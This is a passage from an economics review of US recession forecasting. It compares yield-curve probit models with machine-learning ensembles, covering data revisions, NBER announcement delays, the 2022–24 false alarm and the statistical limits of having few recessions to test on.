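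The survey did better in Ng's moving-window models. At 3 months, the main index had an average importance of 6.4 out of 100, slightly above total employment at 5.1. It was also the top predictor behind the 3-month model's signal for July 2008, more than six months into the recession. At 12 months, three series from the survey (the main index, delivery times and inventories) together scored 12, compared with 50 for the interest-rate spreads. Business surveys may therefore add a little even a year ahead, but importance scores do not measure how much the surveys improve the forecasts.

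The evidence here for consumer sentiment is weaker. Tehranian (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Catch Economic Recessions Using Economic and Market Sentiments?*, started with 75 variables for January 1986 to June 2022 and kept 12, including the annual change in the University of Michigan's sentiment index. Boruta, the selection method, fits random forests to the variables and shuffled copies of them, then keeps the variables that prove more important than the most important copy.

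This test is easy to pass with monthly data, because a slow-moving series can match a whole run of recession months by chance, whereas its shuffled copy changes at random from month to month. The annual changes in Mexican consumer prices and in the price of alcoholic drinks also passed. Tehranian selected the variables using the full dataset before fitting the models. Passing the test does not show that sentiment improves a forecast that already includes spreads and payrolls.

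Consumer sentiment was also low after 2020, but no recession followed, so a model that relied heavily on it would have been prone to a false alarm. Ng's data end in 2011, Berge's in 2013 and Tehranian's in June 2022. Billakanti and Shin's test runs to 2024, but they had dropped the Michigan series. These four studies therefore cannot show whether a gain from consumer sentiment would have lasted through that period.

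### Uncertainty

The VIX, a market-based measure of uncertainty that reflects how much investors expect share prices to swing, is mainly useful for recognising a recession under way. In Berge's single-indicator logits, its ROC AUC was 0.77 for the current month and 0.46 at 12 months. His linear boosting model used it only for the current month, but the non-linear version used it at every horizon, so its effect may be non-linear.

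News coverage appears to help at longer horizons. In *Uncertainty and Forecasts of U.S. Recessions*, Pierdzioch and Gupta (2020) applied boosted stumps to monthly data from 1889 to 2017, which include far more recessions than most studies cover. Asaf Manela and Alan Moreira built the study's uncertainty indexes from the titles and abstracts of front-page *Wall Street Journal* articles, with separate indexes for topics such as war, government policy and securities markets.

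Pierdzioch and Gupta first fitted their model to data up to the end of 1899, then refitted it every month. Adding the news indexes significantly raised the ROC AUC for forecasts of whether the economy would be in recession exactly 12 months later, but not 3 or 6 months later. At 12 months, the term spread had an importance of just over 20%, uncertainty about securities markets about 20%, and uncertainty about war about 10%. The importance of share-price returns fell from almost 30% at 3 months to below 5% at 12 months.

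Some of what the model learned from this long history may no longer apply. The war index improved forecasts mostly before the early 1980s, and the other news indexes have contributed more since then. The term spread has also become more important since the 1960s.

Few economic series go back to 1889, so the comparison model had interest rates, inflation, share prices, oil prices and an exchange rate, but no payrolls or industrial production. The 12-month gain is therefore over a model that used only financial data and prices. Including payrolls and production might not have changed the result much, since they are of little use in forecasting that far ahead.

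## Would the forecasts have worked with the data available at the time?

Payrolls and industrial production are the most useful data for forecasting the next few months, so delays and revisions to these figures affect such forecasts greatly. A researcher testing a model today has complete, revised data. Someone forecasting in 2008 was missing some of the latest month's figures, had only rough first estimates for the months just before, and had no official ruling on whether the past year had been a recession.

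### Late figures that change

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its first payroll estimate about three weeks after the pay period it covers, so September's figure appears in early October. In the finished spreadsheet, that figure is in the September row, next to September's interest rates. A test that uses the whole row for a forecast dated September therefore includes a number that wasn't published until October.

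The first estimate is also incomplete, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects replies for only 10 to 16 days before publishing it and many employers miss the deadline. The Bureau publishes a second and a third estimate over the next two months as late replies arrive. The figure then does not change until the annual benchmarking, when the Bureau checks its survey against a fuller count of jobs.

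Since 2003, the first and third estimates of the monthly change in US payrolls have differed by 51,000 jobs on average, but some revisions are much larger. For June 2025, the first estimate was a gain of 147,000 jobs, the second a gain of 14,000, and the third a loss of 13,000. A decision tree that splits on whether payrolls fell would have put June on one branch using the estimate available in July and on the other using the one available in September.

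### Waiting for the committee

A model learns from months already labelled as recession or expansion, and those labels become available later than any of the other data. The announcement dates in the table come from NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements*. NBER made no formal announcements before 1979, according to its *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions*.

| Peak | Announced | Delay in months | Trough | Announced | Delay in months |
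|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 3 June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | 8 July 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981 | 6 January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | 8 July 1983 | 8 |
| July 1990 | 25 April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | 22 December 1992 | 21 |
| March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 17 July 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 |
| February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 15 |

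The NBER's dating committee took about seven months on average to announce a peak and fifteen to announce a trough. The recessions of 1990–91 and 2020 were already over when it announced their start, and the 2001 recession was in its last month.

A forecaster has to decide how to treat the months in between. One option is to assume that the last announced state continues, which is how the St. Louis Fed builds past vintages of its recession series. Chung followed this rule and warns that it can bias the estimates, especially around troughs. In August 2010, it would have added 14 false recession months to the 18 real ones of 2008–09. The yield curve was steep during those 14 months of recovery, so a model meant to recognise a current recession would have learned to associate a steep curve with recession. The other option is to leave out the latest year or two, which avoids false labels but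 loses the most recent evidence.

### What a forecaster knew in September 2008

An economist running a recession model on 16 September 2008, nearly nine months after the official peak, would have had payroll figures up to August. The table compares the monthly changes (in thousands of jobs) published by then with those in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment in January 2010* (2010).

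| Month of 2008 | Published by mid-September 2008 | Published in February 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| January | −76 | −10 |
| February | −83 | −50 |
| March | −88 | −33 |
| April | −67 | −149 |
| May | −47 | −231 |
| June | −100 | −193 |
| July | −60 | −210 |
| August | −84 | −334 |
| Total | −605 | −1,210 |

Later revisions exactly doubled the loss of 605,000 jobs reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment in August 2008* (2008). The change in pattern matters even more for a forecasting model. The figures available at the time showed employers cutting between 47,000 and 100,000 jobs a month, with no sign of acceleration. Similar losses had occurred well into an expansion, when the third estimates for May, June and July 2003 were between −57,000 and −83,000. In the revised figures, the monthly loss grows from 10,000 to 334,000, which looks like an economy falling into a deep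 recession.

The figures kept changing after 2010. A March 2021 vintage from the St. Louis Fed shows a gain of 11,000 jobs in January 2008 and a loss of 240,000 in April 2008.

The missing 605,000 jobs are less than half of one per cent of a total of more than 137 million, but models usually work with monthly changes, and the errors are very large relative to those. The errors also went mostly in one direction. In 11 of the 12 months of 2008, the third estimate showed a weaker job market than the first. August's loss grew from 84,000 in the first estimate to 127,000 in the third, and later annual revisions brought it to 334,000. A test that used only third estimates would therefore still have missed most of the correction.

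Industrial production looked even healthier until 15 September 2008, with growth of 0.4% and 0.2% in the two latest months. That day, the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2008) cut those figures to 0.2% and 0.1% and reported that output fell 1.1% in August, partly because production of motor vehicles and parts dropped 11.9%. The release also announced an annual revision for March 2009, in which any change of method would alter the index back to 1972. Revisions can therefore change the data on past recessions used to train a model, as well as the latest readings.

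Some of the data available in 2008 contained a clear warning. An archived employment table from that year, *United States*, shows the unemployment rate rising from 5.0% in December 2007 to 6.1% in August 2008.

As for labels, the committee's latest announced turning point was still the trough of November 2001. A careful forecaster might have noted that, since 1980, the committee had never taken more than nine months to announce a peak. A peak before December 2007 should therefore have been public by September 2008, so the months up to and including December could count as expansion. That was correct, but by mid-October the same reasoning would have wrongly labelled January 2008, the first month of the recession, as expansion. A forecaster who carried the last announced state forward would have trained the model with all eight months from January to August 2008 labelled as expansion.

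### Why interest rates escape most of this

Treasury yields and share prices are available the same day and are not revised later. An economist on 16 September 2008 could see the previous day's term spread, and today's databases contain practically the same number. With revised data, the yield-curve probit therefore appears about as accurate as it really was, while a model that uses payrolls and production gets better inputs than it could have had at the time. Late recession labels affect both kinds of model, but data revisions favour the one with many economic indicators.

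The distortion should therefore be largest at short horizons. A 12-month forecast that relies on interest-rate spreads has little to lose.

Using vintages only partly solves the problem of data revisions, because in any vintage statisticians have revised the old months many times and the newest ones hardly at all. A model fitted in September 2008 was trained on thoroughly revised payroll figures for 1974 and 1982, but its forecasts relied on first estimates for the latest months. Training on first estimates throughout would be more consistent, but FRED-MD's vintages go back only to August 1999.

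Among the larger studies, only Chung's and Maas's ran their tests on vintages. This was laborious for Chung, who had to rebuild the money-supply figures from other vintages and collect the recession dates by hand from the committee's announcements because those series had no early vintages. Ng, Berge, Billakanti and Shin, and Puglia and Tucker used revised data. Nyman and Ormerod fall in between, since they used the third estimate of GDP and mostly financial predictors. Data availability was of little concern in Choi and colleagues' main test, which used only Treasury yields and training data that ended in 1995, three years after the committee had announced the latest trough.

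Several researchers also treated each month's recession label as if it were known immediately. Billakanti and Shin add each month's label as their window expands, so by September 2008 their model had learned from at least eight months of a recession that had not yet been announced, which may have helped it with the rest of that recession. Ng's models could use whether the economy was in recession four months earlier as a predictor. Puglia and Tucker start each test cycle in the month after a trough, which in 2001 was 19 months before the committee announced that trough.

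### Four methods combined, in real time

Maas (2019), in *Nowcasting and forecasting US recessions*, combined elastic net, random forests, gradient boosting and support-vector machines into one forecast and compared it with eight probits. The models predicted whether the economy would be in recession in the current quarter or in a specific quarter up to four quarters ahead. The test ran from 1999Q3 to 2019Q1, with forecasts made at the end of the second month of each quarter.

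Maas trained the machine-learning models on the FRED-MD vintage available at each date. Where a series ended earlier than the others, Maas filled the gap with a forecast from that series' own past. Maas withheld the recession and expansion labels for the latest four completed quarters, which was nearly always enough to exclude labels not yet known at the time. Assuming the delay was constant, the only exception was May 2003, when the training data would have included 2002Q1 as an expansion quarter two months before the committee announced the trough.

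The method for combining the forecasts is called the Super Learner. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training data into five parts, fit every candidate model on four of them and predict the fifth, until each quarter has a prediction from each candidate.
2. Find the weights that make the combined prediction as accurate as possible.
3. Refit every candidate on all the training data and apply the weights to the new forecasts.

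With $\hat p_{k,i}$ as candidate $k$'s prediction for quarter $i$, the weights solve

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\sum_i\Bigl(y_i-\sum_k \alpha_k\,\hat p_{k,i}\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{with } \alpha_k\ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_k\alpha_k=1$$

In theory, the combination does at least as well as its best candidate, given enough data. Maas had 1,289 candidates at each horizon, of which 1,200 were boosting models with different settings. The first training sample had 156 quarters and six recessions, which is very little data for choosing among so many candidates. The weights also varied over time and by horizon. Random forests received weight in the current-quarter forecast only early in the test, while boosting had the largest share of the weight at the four-quarter horizon.

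Four of the rival probits used a forecast of GDP growth as their only predictor. These forecasts came from two kinds of neural network, a dynamic factor model and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The other four used the term spread, its value six months earlier and one more predictor. The table gives the ROC AUCs.

| Model | Current quarter | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
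|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Learner | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.827 | 0.834 | 0.778 |
| Growth forecast: multilayer perceptron (neural network) | 0.944 | 0.918 | 0.784 | 0.521 | 0.121 |
| Growth forecast: extreme learning machine (neural network) | 0.944 | 0.915 | 0.781 | 0.569 | 0.192 |
| Growth forecast: dynamic factor model | 0.981 | 0.960 | 0.915 | 0.761 | 0.141 |
| Growth forecast: professional forecasters | 0.994 | 0.897 | 0.611 | 0.357 | 0.126 |
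| Term spread + payrolls | 0.937 | 0.882 | 0.850 | 0.851 | 0.826 |
| Term spread + S&P 500 return | 0.973 | 0.965 | 0.915 | 0.819 | 0.788 |
| Term spread + 1-year yield minus funds rate | 0.959 | 0.945 | 0.925 | 0.909 | 0.846 |
| Term spread + 5-year yield minus funds rate | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.925 | 0.869 |

At least one probit beat the Super Learner at every horizon. For the current quarter, the best predictor was the average growth estimate from a survey of professional forecasters, and using more than a hundred series and four machine-learning methods did not improve on it. The probit with the 5-year spread was best at every horizon from two quarters ahead, and at four quarters all four yield-curve probits beat the Super Learner.

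The growth forecasts did worse than chance at four quarters ahead. The model's ROC AUC was 0.126, which means it ranked the quarters almost backwards. This is probably because economists expected healthy growth a year before both recessions in the test and weaker growth in much of the recovery after 2009.

Three and four quarters ahead, the Super Learner gave a higher probability of recession before the 2007–09 recession than the rival models did, but its probability also fluctuated more than those of the yield-curve probits, which lowered its score. At the shortest horizons, it was quicker than most models to signal that a recession was ending. Maas calls it an all-rounder and argues that central banks' bond purchases since the financial crisis have made the yield curve less reliable. The purchases may have had that effect, but the test offers little evidence of it because the test period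 includes no recession after 2009.

The comparison somewhat favours the probits. Maas took the probits' extra predictors from Liu and Moench, who had picked them for their performance on data up to 2011, which included both recessions in Maas's test. A forecaster in 1999 could not have known to add the 5-year spread. Maas also took the series for the yield-curve probits from the St. Louis Fed's general database and does not mention vintages. This makes no difference for yields or share prices but may have improved the payroll version's results, though it still did worse than both versions with a second spread at every horizon.

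The gaps between the better models are also uncertain. The test contains only nine recession quarters, and most scores have standard errors of about 0.10 to 0.13. Maas estimated these errors by resampling eight-year blocks, and a twenty-year test holds only two or three such blocks.

### How much do scores fall?

Berge's non-linear boosting scored much higher on revised data at 12 months than Maas's Super Learner did on vintages at four quarters. But Maas also used different predictors, methods and test dates, and quarterly instead of monthly data, so we can't attribute the gap to vintages. Chung's ridge logit shows that a model with many indicators can rank months well by recession risk on vintages, at least when forecasting 3 months ahead.

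Measuring directly how much revisions affect the forecasts would require running the same models on both vintages and revised data, with the target and test months unchanged. Neither Chung's main results nor Maas's include this comparison. Chung cites Tom Stark and Dean Croushore (2002), who found that the choice of data affects forecasts, but their finding is not an estimate for recession models. FRED-MD's vintages would allow the experiment for the recessions of 2001, 2007–09 and 2020. Billakanti and Shin's 3-month model would be a good one to test, because its large lead over the raw-data models is at the horizon where revisions should matter most.

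## How did the models fare in 2020 and in the false alarm of 2022 to 2024?

Even a researcher who uses data vintages knows which months turned out to be recession months, so the cleanest test of a model is an event that happened after someone built it and published its forecasts. Wright's 2006 yield-curve model soon had such a test. Michaillat, citing a 2011 review by James Hamilton, reports that the model's recession probability reached a high of 50% in April 2007, eight months before the official business-cycle peak, and then fell steadily. On 20 August 2008 it was 0.1%, with ten months of the recession still to come.

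The probit that the New York Fed updates every month has faced two more. The New York Fed's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* (2026) gives its coefficients, which come from data for January 1959 to December 2009:

$$\Pr(y_{t+12}=1)=\Phi(-0.5333-0.6330\,S_t)$$

Forecasts made since 2010 are out of sample, and their only input is the yield spread, which is not revised. A flat yield curve gives a recession probability of 30%. The probability reaches 50% only when the spread falls to −0.84 percentage points.

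### Does the 2020 recession count?

The yield curve inverted in May 2019 and the economy peaked in February 2020, but a pandemic caused the recession. The Cleveland Fed's *Yield Curve and Predicted GDP Growth* still counts it as a success for the curve, among eight consecutive recessions that followed an inversion. Chinn (2026), in *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024*, sets the recession aside because it was atypical.

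The argument for counting 2020 as a hit is that the models forecast whether a recession will happen, not why. Other recessions also had outside triggers, such as the 1973 oil embargo, and researchers keep them in their data. Deciding afterwards which recessions to count, based on their causes, can make a model's record look better or worse.

Bond investors in May 2019 could not have known about a virus that appeared months later, so the yield curve's inversion before the 2020 recession may have been a coincidence. If so, it is not evidence that the curve predicts recessions. But the inversion was not clearly a false alarm either, because nobody can know whether a recession would have come in 2020 without the pandemic.

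On some targets, the yield curve failed to predict the 2020 recession. The 12-month forecasts for March and April 2020 were made in March and April 2019, before the curve inverted, and the New York Fed's formula then gave a probability below 30%. In early July 2019 the model's probability was 33%, according to FXStreet (2019), but that figure used June's average spread and was a forecast for June 2020, when the economy was already expanding again. A forecaster who waited for 50% would have had no warning. The inversion did come in time for forecasts of a recession at any point in the following 12 months.

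The Cleveland Fed also lists three false alarms. Two were inversions, one near the end of 1966 and a long one that began in late 2022. The third was in late 1998, when the yield curve came close to inverting. With the eight recessions, that makes eleven alarms, and the share that came true depends on how one counts 2020.

| How 2020 counts | Alarms that came true, since 1966 | Alarms that came true, from the one before the 1990–91 recession |
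|---|---|---|
| As a hit | 8 of 11 | 4 of 6 |
| Not at all | 7 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| As a false alarm that a pandemic happened to follow | 7 of 11 | 3 of 6 |

Leaving out 2020 makes little difference to the yield curve's long record but lowers its recent one from two correct signals in three to one in two. Leaving it out seems right for judging whether the curve carries information about recessions, but the same rule should then apply to every model. Chung's ridge logit, forecasting one month ahead, missed both months of the 2020 recession, and that failure should not count against the model if the curve gets no credit for the 2019 inversion.

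The 2020 recession was easy to recognise once it had begun, and doing so hardly required machine learning. Michaillat notes that the unemployment rate rose from 3.5% in February to 14.8% in April, while the industrial production index fell from 101.4 to 84.6.

The size of the fall was harder to forecast, as Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found with British data. Only the macroeconomic random forest beat a simple autoregression (a forecast from the series' own past) at forecasting hours worked one month ahead. This method uses trees to vary the coefficients of a regression, so it can forecast values outside the range of past data. Most of the machine-learning methods also wrongly forecast a large fall in the housing component of retail prices. The only recession in their training data was that of 2008–09, when housing and activity collapsed together.

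### The recession that did not come

The yield curve inverted again in late 2022. By May 2023 the New York Fed's recession probability had passed 70%, its highest since 1982, according to Benzinga's *US Economy Alarmed*. This figure is the estimated chance that the US would be in recession in a single month, May 2024, although news reports usually describe it as the chance of a recession within a year. A probability above 70% implies that the spread had fallen below −1.67 percentage points.

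Other yield-curve models gave the same warning. In March 2023 a probit model in a report on FXStreet (2023) put the chance of a recession in the next four quarters at 55%. According to the report, a recession had always followed within a year when the model's estimate passed 50%. The yield-curve model at the consultancy Oxford Economics had been signalling a recession since the last quarter of 2022, and had correctly identified the previous eight.

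No recession came. By May 2024, when Oxford Economics published *Models show risks of US recession are at a two-year low* (2024), it had built new probit models with more predictors because the traditional indicators were performing poorly.

Forecasters who did not rely on the yield curve were sometimes much more accurate. *Can machine learning help predict recessions?* compares Goldman Sachs's 15% recession forecast for 2024 with 69% from the New York Fed's model, 50% from a survey of economists and 84% from a poll of chief executives.

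Some probits also gave lower recession probabilities than the plain spread model. Econbrowser's *Recession Probabilities in Light of the Ever-Receding Recession* compared three probits in 2024, with the plain one fitted to data from 1990 to April 2023. The other two, a larger model and one that removed an estimated term premium from the long rate, both stayed below 50%. The comparison came after a year in which no recession had appeared, however, so forecasters could not have used it in 2022.

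The New York Fed's record since 2010 therefore casts some doubt on the yield curve as a recession predictor. Its model gave a recession probability of about a third in mid-2019, before a recession, and more than twice that in 2023, when none followed. A 70% forecast for a month of expansion has a squared error of 0.49. The constant forecast averages 0.078 on the 1990–2024 test, so a few such months make a Brier score much worse.

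Estimated recession probabilities also stayed high after the inversion ended. In the New York Fed's *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (2025), Richard Crump and Nikolay Gospodinov used a probit on the 10-year minus 1-year spread to estimate a 51% chance that a recession would start within a year of 15 April 2025. To see how much this estimate depended on the particular history in the data, they reshuffled blocks of past yields and growth 999 times and re-estimated the model each time, which gave a 68% interval of 39% to 64%.

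Crump and Gospodinov also added the gap between the 3-month yield and its three-year average, an idea close to Wright's use of the funds rate. This raised the probability to 75%, with a narrower interval of 67% to 82%. About eighteen months earlier, the same model's probability had been 83%. The extra predictor raises the probabilities around past recessions, but here it made a false alarm worse.

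Coe and Vahey (2025) evaluated real-time probit forecasts in *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions* and concluded that the yield spread still predicts recessions relatively well at longer horizons, as do financial conditions. But their evaluation stops at the end of 2023, before the months for which the New York Fed's model gave its highest recession probabilities.

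The yield curve, leading indicators and unemployment all gave false signals of recession, though they had rarely all been wrong together. DeAntonio, Hopkins and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Term Forecasting*, group the curve with the Conference Board's leading index and the Sahm rule in slides headed "Recession Bellwethers Fail to Deliver". The Sahm rule signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a point above its low of the past year, and they call this its first false signal. Michaillat's detection algorithm, run as if in real time from 1978, detects all six recessions, and its only mistake is to count the labour-market slowdown of 2023–24 as a seventh.

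### Could refitting repair the probit?

Chinn added the new data to a probit on the term spread and the short-term interest rate and estimated the coefficients again, counting a probability above 33% as a recession signal. Fitted to 1960–2018, the model caught every recession since 1960 except the pandemic one, and gave a false alarm for 2024. Fitted to the full sample, it missed the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09 as well, and still gave the false alarm.

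Refitting failed because a deep inversion without a recession lowers the estimated risk for all inversions, including the shallower ones that did precede recessions. Changing the cut-off would not help, because the refitted model's probability is above 33% for 2024 and below 33% for the three recessions it no longer catches. Any cut-off low enough to catch those recessions would also flag 2024. The model needs another predictor or a different form.

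Menzie Chinn and Laurent Ferrara looked for one in *Missing Recessions*, a 2026 paper that Chinn summarises in Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026). They measure fit with a pseudo-R², the probit's rough equivalent of the share of variation explained. The usual version is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\ell}{\ell_0}$$

where $\ell$ is the model's log-likelihood and $\ell_0$ is that of a constant forecast. It is 0 for a model no better than the constant and 1 for a perfect one. With the term spread alone, it was 0.33 on data before 2020 and 0.26 on the full sample.

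They consider several explanations for the false alarm:

- The relationship between the curve and recessions changed after 2020. The lower fit on the full sample is consistent with this, and the curve also became less accurate in Canada and Germany.
- The term premium distorted the spread. Adding a separate estimate of the premium barely changed the result.
- The model left out expected unemployment. Adding the expected change in unemployment, and using the funds rate in place of the 3-month rate, took the probability for 2024 below their 40% threshold. But that version missed the 2008–09 recession, and the pseudo-R² hardly moved.
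- The model left out debt. Adding the debt service ratio, the share of income that households and firms spend on interest and repayments, raised the pseudo-R² to 0.57. The model then caught the recessions of 1990–91 and 2008–09 without a false alarm.
- The forecast was unlucky. A recession with a true probability of 70% fails to happen three times in ten.

A rise from 0.26 to 0.57 is very large for one extra predictor, but the result is in-sample. It also came from a search that began because the old model had failed, and such a search will often find something that fits.

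The debt service ratio is more credible than that. Claudio Borio and co-authors had proposed it as a recession predictor by 2018, well before the inversion, so nobody invented it to explain 2024. And when Chinn and Ferrara estimated the model using only data from before 2020, it predicted the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2008–09 and gave no alarm for 2024, which is better evidence than the 0.57. It did not predict the 2020 recession, as one would expect if the cause was a virus.

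Still, debt was chosen over the alternatives after the outcome was known. A forecaster in 2022 could have chosen another published improvement, such as Wright's addition of the federal funds rate, and Chinn's model with a short rate gave the false alarm anyway.

In *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?*, Chen tested the same idea in eight countries. He fitted probits to data from 1995 to 2021 and scored their 12-month-ahead forecasts from 2022 to early 2026. In the United States, the probits using the spread, with or without a short rate, gave a high probability of recession in 2024, and adding the debt service ratio lowered it. The ratio improved the Brier score in Canada, Italy, Sweden, Britain and the United States, but worsened it in France, Germany and Japan.

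The American improvement is weaker evidence for the ratio than it seems, because the test period contained no recession. The Brier score was therefore just the average squared probability, and any predictor that lowered the probabilities would have improved it, even one unrelated to recessions. Chen's reference score of 0.25 is not a useful benchmark here, since always forecasting 0% would have scored a perfect 0. For Germany, Chen finds that the ratio substantially raised recession probabilities, whereas Chinn and Ferrara find that it explains the missing recession there and in the United States.

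### Where are the machine-learning forecasts?

Random forests, boosting and penalised regressions had been in the recession literature for most of a decade when the yield curve inverted in 2022. Yet dated probabilities from such models, published during the inversion, are very hard to find. With so few forecasts on record, the best recent test of the yield curve can't be used to judge the machine-learning models. *Can machine learning help predict recessions?* concludes "Not really", citing noisy data and models that are difficult to interpret.

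Most of the evidence for those years is retrospective. FactSet (2024), a data vendor, fitted a model to past recession risk and ranked the predictors by their Shapley values. The most influential were the Chicago Fed's activity index, the Kansas City Fed's financial stress index and the monthly change in payrolls. Yazdani's forest readings for 2022–24 are also retrospective, published in 2026. He reports that every class of model did worse in 2020–24 than in earlier periods, especially linear ones. The only recession months in that period are in early 2020, so the results are far better evidence about false alarms than about detection.

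Billakanti and Shin's expanding-window test also reaches December 2024, but its 12-month forecast for that month uses indicators from December 2023. The 12-month scores therefore cover only about half of the inversion, and a model that kept giving high probabilities throughout 2024 would not have scored worse for it.

A reconstructed forecast can mislead even when the researcher is honest. The researcher may refit the model month by month using only earlier data, but still chooses the predictors, method and settings knowing that no recession came. A version that gave a 90% probability of recession for 2024 would also be less likely to be published. Forecasts published before the outcome was known avoid this problem.

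The clearest series of such forecasts comes from Moody's Analytics, and it starts after the inversion. *Near-Term Forecasting* presents the model as a new approach for a time when the traditional indicators had proved unreliable. The model is a tree ensemble, and its recession probability is the share of trees that predict a recession, so one tree in three gives 33%. As the trouble with calibrating random forests showed, that share need not match how often recessions actually follow.

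In August 2025 the model estimated a 49% chance of a recession in the next 12 months, according to Fortune (2025). In October, DeAntonio and colleagues reported that building permits, factory and construction employment, jobless claims and a composite leading index were raising the probability, while share prices, market volatility and the yield curve were lowering it. The 2025 warning came mainly from the real economy, unlike the 2022 alarm, which came from the yield curve.

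The reading for February 2026 was again 49%. Fortune (2026) attributed the latest rise mainly to weak labour-market figures that predated the war with Iran pushing up oil prices. For March, *The Economic Outlook* (Zandi, 2026) showed 40%. Mark Zandi, the firm's chief economist, evidently considered the risk to be rising despite the lower figure, as the presentation was subtitled "Recession Risks Rising". Axios' *A new recession red flag* (2026) gave 45% on 8 April, and added that consumer spending was holding up and AI data centres were supporting investment.

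The twelve months after August 2025 have passed, apparently without a recession. If so, a 49% forecast for that period has a squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.06 for a constant forecast of 25.4%, the base rate for the 12-month window in Puglia and Tucker's data. This is only one outcome, and 49% is hardly a confident prediction. The windows for the February and March readings do not close until early 2027.

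### Late 2026

By late 2026 most of the main gauges were not signalling a recession. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals across four measures* (2026) gives the figures as of 23 November for the Sahm rule, unemployment, jobless claims and the 10-year minus 2-year spread. The table adds the latest model readings.

| Gauge | Reading | Date or target |
|---|---|---|
| New York Fed probit | 15.2% | For July 2027, from a spread of 0.78 in July 2026 |
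| Cleveland Fed model | 10.6% | One year ahead, from a spread of 0.83 in October 2026 |
| Michaillat's detection algorithm | 0% | August 2026 |
| Sahm rule | 0 (signal above 0.5) | As of 23 November 2026 |
| 10-year minus 2-year spread | +0.29 points | As of 23 November 2026 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.1%, equal to its one-year low | As of 23 November 2026 |
| Initial jobless claims, four-week average | 198,000, 1.3% above the one-year low | As of 23 November 2026 |

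The gap between the two Fed models' forecasts comes mostly from the models themselves, since the New York Fed's formula would give 14.5% for the October spread of 0.83. Michaillat retrained his algorithm on data to the end of 2025 and kept only versions with no past errors, so it was bound to give 0% for the slowdown of 2023–24. Its 0% for August 2026 is a genuine result because that month falls after the training data.

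Traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of a recession in 2026 near zero, a record low, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026) reported on 8 November. With under two months of the year left, that price carries little information about 2027.

The NBER has not dated any recession since the pandemic one in 2020, according to Michaillat's October 2026 list of its announcements. Since 1980 the committee has taken at most twelve months to announce a peak, so a peak in 2023 or 2024 would almost certainly be public by now. One in the second half of 2026 might not have been announced yet.

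## How much can so few recessions prove?

The false alarm of 2022–24 greatly weakens the yield curve's record because that record includes so few recessions. NBER dates nine US recessions since 1960 and only four since 1990. The last four peaks were almost ten years apart on average, and at that pace the next four would take until about 2060.

### Why 36 recession months are not 36 observations

The four recessions since 1990 contain 36 months, but those months are not independent observations. Thirty-two of them followed another recession month, so anyone who knew last month's state could usually guess this month's. Forecast errors also come in runs. A model that missed May 2001 because housing was still strong probably missed June for the same reason.

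A rough formula shows how much information this costs. If each month's value has correlation $\rho$ with the previous month's, and the correlation fades geometrically, the average of $n$ months is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent months. For the series of recession and expansion months from 1990 to 2024, $\rho$ is about 0.88. The 420 months are then worth about 27 independent ones, of which two or three would be recession months.

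Standard methods often ignore the fact that recession months come in runs. The logit in Chung, for instance, treats the monthly outcomes as "independent Bernoulli random variables", or separate tosses of a weighted coin. Forecasts made under this usual assumption may still be good, but the confidence intervals will be too narrow unless the indicators fully explain the runs.

The same problem affects the ROC AUC. For a score of 0.90 on 36 recession months and 384 expansion months, the textbook formula gives a standard error of 0.035. If each recession counts as one observation and the expansion months are reduced in the same proportion, the sample shrinks to 4 recession and 43 expansion observations, and the standard error rises to 0.105. Maas's block bootstrap produced standard errors of about that size. Lahiri and Yang (2018), in *Confidence Bands for ROC Curves With Serially Dependent Data*,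 found in simulations that conventional confidence bands contain the true curve less often than they should. They propose wider bands that allow for serial dependence, but the theory behind those bands assumes a long sample.

### What can four hits show?

Suppose one method catches all four recessions since 1990 and its rival misses all four. A clearer result is hard to imagine. The sign test asks how often such a lopsided result would occur if the methods were equally good, so that each recession caught by only one of them was a fair coin toss. The chance of four wins in a row is 1 in 16, and either method could have been the lucky one:

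$$p=2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^4=0.125$$

Recession hits alone therefore can't separate two methods at the 5% level. That would take at least six recessions, each caught by the same method and missed by the other. Recessions that both methods catch or both miss don't count, so if the methods disagree about only two of the four, the lowest possible p-value is 0.5.

A perfect record is also weak evidence of how good a method is in the long run. A method that catches 60% of recessions has a 13% chance of catching four out of four ($0.6^4$). The table repeats both calculations for other numbers of recessions. Its last column gives the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the long-run catch rate of a method that has caught every recession so far.

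| Recessions in the test | Lowest possible p-value in the sign test | Chance that a 60% method catches them all | Lowest catch rate consistent with a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 36% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 13% | 40% |
| 6 | 0.031 | 5% | 54% |
| 9 | 0.004 | 1% | 66% |
| 15 | 0.00006 | 0.05% | 78% |

Forecasters can't test a model out of sample on all nine recessions since 1960, because they need some of them to train it. Even a model that catches 90% of recessions has a 34% chance of missing at least one of the next four, so a single miss is a weak reason to drop it.

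### How much do the expansion months add?

Forecasters also care about false alarms, and the sign test above leaves out the 384 expansion months. Those months add information, but less than 384 independent observations would, because false alarms also come in episodes. For example, the yield curve's alarm of 2022–24 was one mistake that lasted many months.

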